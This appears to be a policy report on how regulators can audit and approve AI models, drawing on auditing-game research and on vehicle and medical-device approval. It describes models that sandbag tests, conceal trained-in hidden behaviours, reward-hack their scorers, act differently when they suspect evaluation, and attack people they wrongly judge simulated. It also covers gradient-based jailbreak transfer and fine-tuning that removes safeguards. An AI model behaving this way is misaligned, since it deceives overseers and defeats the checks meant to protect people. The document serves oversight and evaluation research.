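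Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are simulated can do as much damage as one that doesn't care whether it harms people.

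Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being evaluated. A regulator who sees only the improved result can't tell which explanation is right.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, testers can replay real requests, which contain fewer clues that it is being tested, and see whether the failure rate rises. They can also run the same task twice, changing only the details that make it look like a test. With white-box access, they can weaken the internal signals associated with suspecting a test and observe how the model behaves, although this may also disrupt other processing.

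Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest check but may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument that testers need more than the ability to send prompts. They write that, in general, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An auditor can use a black-box test to show that a failure exists, but needs some understanding of how the model works to argue that one doesn't.

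They also argue that a black-box tester can't examine the parts of a service separately, so she may be unable to tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. Her results depend heavily on which prompts she thinks of, and a developer who knows her tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer.

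White-box access makes it easier to search for failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. She can use it to find the changes most likely to break the safeguards, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from people who did this calculation on an open model and tried the result on the closed one. If Heron withstands the stronger attacks found this way, officials have better evidence that it will withstand weaker ones.

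An auditor who can train the model further can check whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards.

They also explain how white-box access could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Even if she tried hundreds of conversations and found no flattery, the next one might contain it. But if no classifier could determine from the model's internal calculations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base the flattery on. In practice, a capable model's calculations will nearly always contain this information, so this kind of evidence will seldom be available.

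Casper and colleagues concede that interpretability methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including manually written prompts. Their paper shows which techniques each level of access permits, but not how many more faults those techniques help an auditor find. A regulator needs to know that before fighting a provider for access.

They argue separately for access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results, and current practice supports this argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on that report alone. Such a review can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but it can't establish whether the evidence is accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

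METR (2026) had more access when it evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release. It could query the model, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and let it interview a researcher. METR used all three sources to conclude that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. For its broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic, METR referred readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Prompts alone could not have answered that question, because it concerns the company's work as well as the model.

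### Auditing games

Researchers can measure the value of access by hiding a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, the scoring system supposedly preferred recipes with chocolate in them, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find this objective without knowing what it was.

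Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues write that those three succeeded because they had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and failed.

This is encouraging for inspectors, but only one team worked without inside access, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. It also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The data included documents that described the scoring errors, and an inspector with a good search tool might have found those documents without using the weights. A real developer's files are unlikely to describe a hidden fault so directly.

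*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which means doing badly in a test on purpose. A model might do this to seem less dangerous than it is. A red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which ones. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90 percent confident about every sandbagger and no more than 50 percent confident about any model that wasn't sandbagging, and it had to give clear evidence for each identification. Regulators would need a similar standard, since a false accusation could keep an honest provider's model off the market. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

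### Access, data and compute in three audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked in November 2026 how much access an audit needs, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied the probes' size, number of queries and level of access to the model, and repeated each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score or word probabilities, then more and more of the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

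| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to find | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
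| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one internal layer |

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor estimating one mostly needs more outputs. More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Suppose a lender approves 62 percent of men and 54 percent of women, a gap of 8 percentage points. An auditor who tried 50 applications from each group would typically be wrong by about 10 points, more than the gap itself. With 5,000 from each, the typical error would be about 1 point.

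An auditor cannot determine which measure of fairness to use from queries or access alone. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending, produced more false alarms for Black defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, so a regulator has to choose the measure before the audit.

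A lender could manipulate a test by swapping the application being tested. If an official asked it to run a woman's application that the model would refuse, the lender could run a similar one that the model approves and report that result as hers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of cheating and measured how often a probe rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

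Probes given only the approval or refusal scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the model's raw score, like the 0.1 in the loan example, raised the probes' scores by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised them by another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it keeps details of the application that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

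These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so deeper access made cheating detectable but far from obvious. A dishonest lender could also try to fake the internal calculations, although Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than faking a yes or no. An official who has the registered weights can more simply run the woman's application herself.

The lie-detection study used versions of the language models Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instructions.

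Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. A regulator negotiating with a reluctant provider could therefore ask for one layer and give up the rest with little effect on the score. But the need for access varied between models. With the reply text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

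The probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With the fullest access and the most data, they scored an average of 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of something dangerous. On one new kind, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training examples often made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds. An official buying a lie detector with an advertised score of 0.99 should ask which kinds of lie it was tested on.

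Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. That seems right, although their numbers are not a guide to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two audits took only five inputs each, and none of the experiments gave the auditor weights or training data.

### When white-box tools did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger auditing game, with 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

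With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0 percent.
- User sampling, in which the model writes what a user might say next, raised it to 53.2 percent.
- Prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6 percent.

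In each case, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three tools were no better than ordinary conversation.

White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average, partly because misleading results led it to look for faults that didn't exist. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

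One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. But when the model had to write users' messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

Despite these results, a customer's account may not give a tester enough access. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a tester write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, and providers may not offer these functions to paying developers either. A regulator should ask for them specifically, because they are easy to provide and reveal none of the weights.

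The agent in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor might make better use of white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had the right evidence but missed its significance. In an audit of a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

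In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools are more useful when a model does not explain itself honestly. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. One example is a model that violates a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models explained their rule honestly, some confidently gave a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

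Asking the models worked at least as well as any white-box tool when they were honest. When they were not, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit. Gradients probably helped more because they measure what would change the decision, whereas many of the other tools mainly show what the model has read. An auditor who learns that a model has detected the words "logging: off" still doesn't know whether they affected its decision.

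Both studies are evidence against the idea that an auditor with the weights will automatically find more. They are weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues, because the auditors couldn't train the model further or read its training data. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that does use further training. The auditor trains a limited part of the model on examples of a suspected behaviour, which can reveal that behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. But the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour, and the paper doesn't establish how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

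All these experiments used faults that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the training that creates them changes only a small part of the model.

Planting faults is a good way to test auditors. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers hid faults in medical prediction models and asked GPT-6 Astra to audit them using only a calculator that could query the model. The calculator concealed the code that added the fault, so the auditor couldn't find the fault just by reading the code. A regulator could test the firms it relies on in the same way, by occasionally sending them a model with a known fault and recording whether they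 find it.

### Matching the access to the question

The table lists the minimum access needed to answer each question. An auditor may want more access to work faster or to be more confident in the answer. The risk of granting it depends on how well the regulator and provider can protect the weights.

| Question | Least access needed | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the service give a particular harmful answer? | Black-box | Skilled testers and enough time |
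| How often does it fail in ordinary use? | Black-box | A random sample of realistic requests |
| Does it treat two groups differently? | Black-box | Many queries and an agreed measure of fairness |
| Does the model refuse a request, or does a filter block it? | Black-box, with the filters switched off | The same requests with the filters on |
| Did the provider report the model's real answer? | Grey-box, with raw scores and internal layers | Several honest answers for comparison, or a registered copy to run instead |
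| Is the model lying? | Grey-box, with one internal layer | Examples of the same kind of lie |
| Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test? | Black-box, if the tests are realistic enough; otherwise white-box | Pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look |
| Can further training bring back a dangerous ability? | De facto white-box, including further training | Chips and examples of the ability |
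| Which decision by the developer caused a fault? | Outside-the-box: training data, code and internal test results | Interviews with staff |
| Does the model have a harmful behaviour that nobody suspects? | No level of access can rule this out | Varied prompts, training data and reports from users, which may reveal one |

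## Approving learned systems and keeping the approval valid

Regulators already approve cars and medical devices whose behaviour comes partly from training, even though no test or inspection can rule out every harmful behaviour in a learned model. They examine the company as well as the product, and they keep collecting evidence after sale. They also decide which updates need a new approval. This may be the hardest part to copy for advanced AI because providers change their models often.

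### Driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how driverless vehicles get approval in the EU. It covers vehicles that work within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must define the vehicle's "operational design domain", the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather.

The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. Road tests alone can't show that a vehicle meets it. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 34 years, during which the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times.

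Regulators therefore combine several kinds of evidence. The United Nations' new global rules, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises them, require:

1. a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, testing changes and learning from incidents
2. a safety case, which argues in writing that the vehicle is safe enough
3. tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
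4. monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use

According to UN News (2026), auditors check the safety management system, which has to cover the vehicle's whole life, and manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. Manufacturers can do this by driving the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing the results. Track tests can include events too dangerous to stage in traffic, such as a child running out from behind a van, while road tests include unplanned events.

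Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. The manufacturer might support this with three smaller claims, each with its own evidence: the sensors detect people at night from 60 metres, the car then brakes in time, and it stops safely if a camera fails. If the night tests used only people in light-coloured clothes, a reviewer can trace the weakness in the argument to the first of these claims.

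The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel text is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 should normally take effect in early 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes it harder to cheat as Volkswagen did, because no single published test decides the result. But officials have to judge whether a safety case is good enough, and two authorities could disagree.

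The rules are also unfinished. In May the drafters still listed system updates and their thresholds as further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

The EU at first let manufacturers sell only a small series of driverless vehicles, up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. In March 2026 it began removing that limit for cars that park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). It makes sense to start with parking, the easiest case, because cars move slowly in car parks, which are small and easy to map.

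### Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised for use in the Netherlands. The system uses neural networks to steer, brake and change lanes, but RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. The system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, so RDW used an exemption for new technology, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The exemption requires an equivalent level of safety.

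RDW studied Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs by RDW and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, after checking how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

RDW compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. Using the same make of car is sensible, but people driving test cars may pay more attention than customers who have used the system for months. A week after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, raised this problem in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked RDW to publish its evidence and explain how it had assessed overreliance, which American investigators had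 found contributed to two fatal crashes with assisted driving systems.

Most of that evidence is still secret. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that the data were misleading and said it had relied on verified European data and its own tests. If so, the approval may be sound even if the criticised statistics were poor, but outsiders can't check this. RDW also weakened its claim about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe"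 in June.

After approving the system, RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. By June, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". This is good evidence against common faults but provides little evidence about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so we would expect only about 0.12 deaths if ordinary cars drove 24 million kilometres.

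Other countries objected to a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, which would allow 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. In November Tesla cut the margin to 10 percent and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW assessed the changes, found they would not make the car drive worse, and decided the approval did not need amending, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW notified nine other countries that had accepted its approval.

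EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, one of the strongest critics, now plans to vote in favour. By early December twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval, but according to Jakobi all the national approvals will lapse after six months if the vote fails.

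The dispute over speeding shows a limit of technical testing. RDW could measure how well the car drove at 120 km/h, but it could not determine by testing whether a car should help its driver break the law. An AI regulator will face many such questions and should settle them in published requirements before it tests anything.

### Approving changes in advance

Frequent retraining creates a problem for medical regulators. In the United States, the maker of an approved device usually needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months might always have an application in progress.

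Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

A hypothetical program flags brain scans that show signs of bleeding. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it twice a year on scans from new machines. Each new version can go to hospitals at once, but only if it finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it. If the maker wants the program to detect tumours too, it must submit a new application, because the plan covers only bleeding. As with Heron's tests, the maker also needs fresh cases from time to time.

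These plans suit a program that does one task with a right answer. Heron's developer could write such a plan for translation or arithmetic but would struggle to state in advance what every future version should do with every request.

### Deciding when an update matters

UN Regulation 156 deals with software updates to vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it can manage updates safely. Before each update, it must work out whether the change affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If not, it can release the update and keep a record. If so, the manufacturer must go to the approval authority, which may accept the change under the existing approval, extend the approval or ask for new tests.

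Each approved system has a version identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the regulation number, such as R171SWIN for driver assistance under Regulation 171. An inspector can read it through the car's electronic port. The manufacturer must keep a list of the software versions covered by each identifier, with data such as hashes for checking them.

Unlike a hash, the RXSWIN changes only when an update requires an extended or new approval, so an inspector can use it to identify which approval applies. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change is important enough to need approval, as with online gambling systems in Nevada. An AI register could record both a hash for every version and an approval number that changes only when an update needs a new decision.

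The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, much like under the FDA's approach. The definition covers systems rather than general-purpose models.

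The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private verifiers, defines a substantial modification differently, as a significant change in a model's deployment that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing weights, adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model. This is nearly circular, because the developer has to know whether a change needs a risk assessment before it knows whether the change is substantial. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. A substantial modification also has milder consequences than in Europe, because the developer must publish a report by the time it deploys the change but doesn't need anyone's approval.

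The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which covers a broader discussion draft, lists "substantial modification" among the defined terms but mentions a reporting duty only for new models.

### Four changes to one product

Suppose a regulator has approved the Heron-based program that sorts patients in emergency departments. The program reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient, and the nurse decides. The AI Act lists emergency triage as high-risk. The company that sells the program now wants to make four changes.

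| Change | What changes in the register | What it should need |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt that asks for shorter explanations | Hash of the system prompt | Notice |
| A tool that lets Heron read patients' earlier records | Hash of the tool settings | Retest |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 past cases | Hash of the weights | Retest |
| Heron's successor as the base model | Nearly everything | New approval |

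The new prompt leaves Heron's task unchanged, so a notice should be enough. But the company should first run a standard test, because a few words can have unexpected effects. Say the test has 3,000 urgent cases and the approved version wrongly rates 30 of them, or 1 percent, as not urgent. The regulator could allow up to 45 such errors. If the new prompt had doubled the true error rate to 2 percent, the test would catch it about 97 percent of the time. A version as good as the approved one would fail less than 1 percent of the time. A prompt that changed the instructions on chest pain would need a proper retest, since it would alter the medical advice.

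Giving Heron old records may improve its suggestions. But records can be wrong or belong to another patient, and a document might contain text that Heron treats as an instruction. The old test cases had no records attached, so they can't reveal these faults, and the company needs new cases with records. If the tool instead let Heron order medicines without asking the nurse, the product would need a new approval, because the approved program only gave advice and a person could catch its mistakes.

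Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which could change any of its answers. It can also remove safeguards, so a retest should cover refusals and privacy as well as triage. If the original approval included a plan for this kind of fine-tuning, the company could run the retest itself and send the results to the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator should choose the test cases.

A new base model needs a new approval even if it scores better on every existing test. It may fail in ways that the old model didn't, and nobody chose the old tests with those failures in mind. The second approval should still be quicker, because the regulator has already examined the company's procedures and how nurses use the program.

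The AI Act has no equivalent of the retest in the table. It requires a new assessment for a substantial modification and none for any other change. A provider facing a full assessment for a small improvement may delay the improvement or describe it as minor. An intermediate step would reduce that temptation.

Small changes can also add up. If 20 new prompts each raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would rise from 1 percent to 3 percent, although no version would look much worse than the one before. The company should therefore compare every version with the approved one, not with the previous one.

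None of this works if Heron's developer changes the model without telling the triage company. The regulator should require the company to use a fixed version of Heron and to have a contract guaranteeing notice before the developer withdraws that version.

### Narrowing Waymo's permission

Regulators also need a way to respond when an approved system proves faulty. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several taxis had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

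The taxis kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, the distance covered makes it strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they mostly drive.

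Waymo's driving record is much weaker evidence about construction closures on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles in that record were probably on city streets, and closures are rare even on freeways. California was right to act after a few incidents without waiting for an injury, and to let the city service continue, since removing it would probably have put some passengers into more dangerous cars.

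California could do this because roads divide easily into freeways and city streets. An approval for an AI service should also be divided, for example by tool, language or group of users, so that officials can suspend one part without the rest. If Heron's triage program began misreading children's symptoms, the regulator could restrict it to adults that day. This works only while the provider controls the service, so it doesn't work for open-weight models that people run themselves.

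### Models without a fixed use

The main objection to approving frontier models is that they have no operational design domain. A driverless taxi operates within a mapped area, and a program for brain scans has one task. People can ask Heron for a poem, a tax return or help with a virus, and will find uses its developer didn't anticipate. A regulator can't test it for every use, so no one would know enough to approve it as "safe for general use".

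One reply is to approve particular uses rather than the general model, as with the triage program. This works well where a company sells a product for a known purpose, because the regulator can define and count errors. But it does nothing to prevent the worst uses of a general-purpose model, such as making a biological weapon, because users choose those in secret and won't apply for approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, and the FRONTIER Act partly follows this idea. A licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safety procedures are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would be continuous, so a new version would not restart it. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless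 it had reported the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. The draft Great American AI Act, by contrast, would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited.

A company assessment can show that a developer looks for dangers and acts on what it finds, but not that a particular model is safe. The UN rules therefore require evidence about the vehicle as well as an audit of its manufacturer.

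A safety case can provide that evidence without listing every use, because it can start from a harm. Heron's developer might claim that Heron will not give a person without scientific training enough help to make a nerve agent. It could argue that Heron refuses such requests, that a separate filter blocks answers that get past the refusals, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Reviewers could challenge each step, and might find that a single trick defeats both the refusals and the filter, in which case having both adds little protection.

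Safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer has a stronger motive to conclude that its system is safe, because its product launch depends on that conclusion. The regulator should therefore choose the reviewers and pay them to look for flaws in the safety case.

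The most practical arrangement for a frontier model is to require a safety case for a short list of severe harms and to assess the company regularly. Type approval should be reserved for products with a defined use. The safety case should also state what evidence would prove it wrong. For example, if the argument that a model won't help users make nerve agents depends on a filter, and testers later find a reliable way past it, the developer should have to switch off the affected functions until it has repaired the filter and officials have tested the repair.
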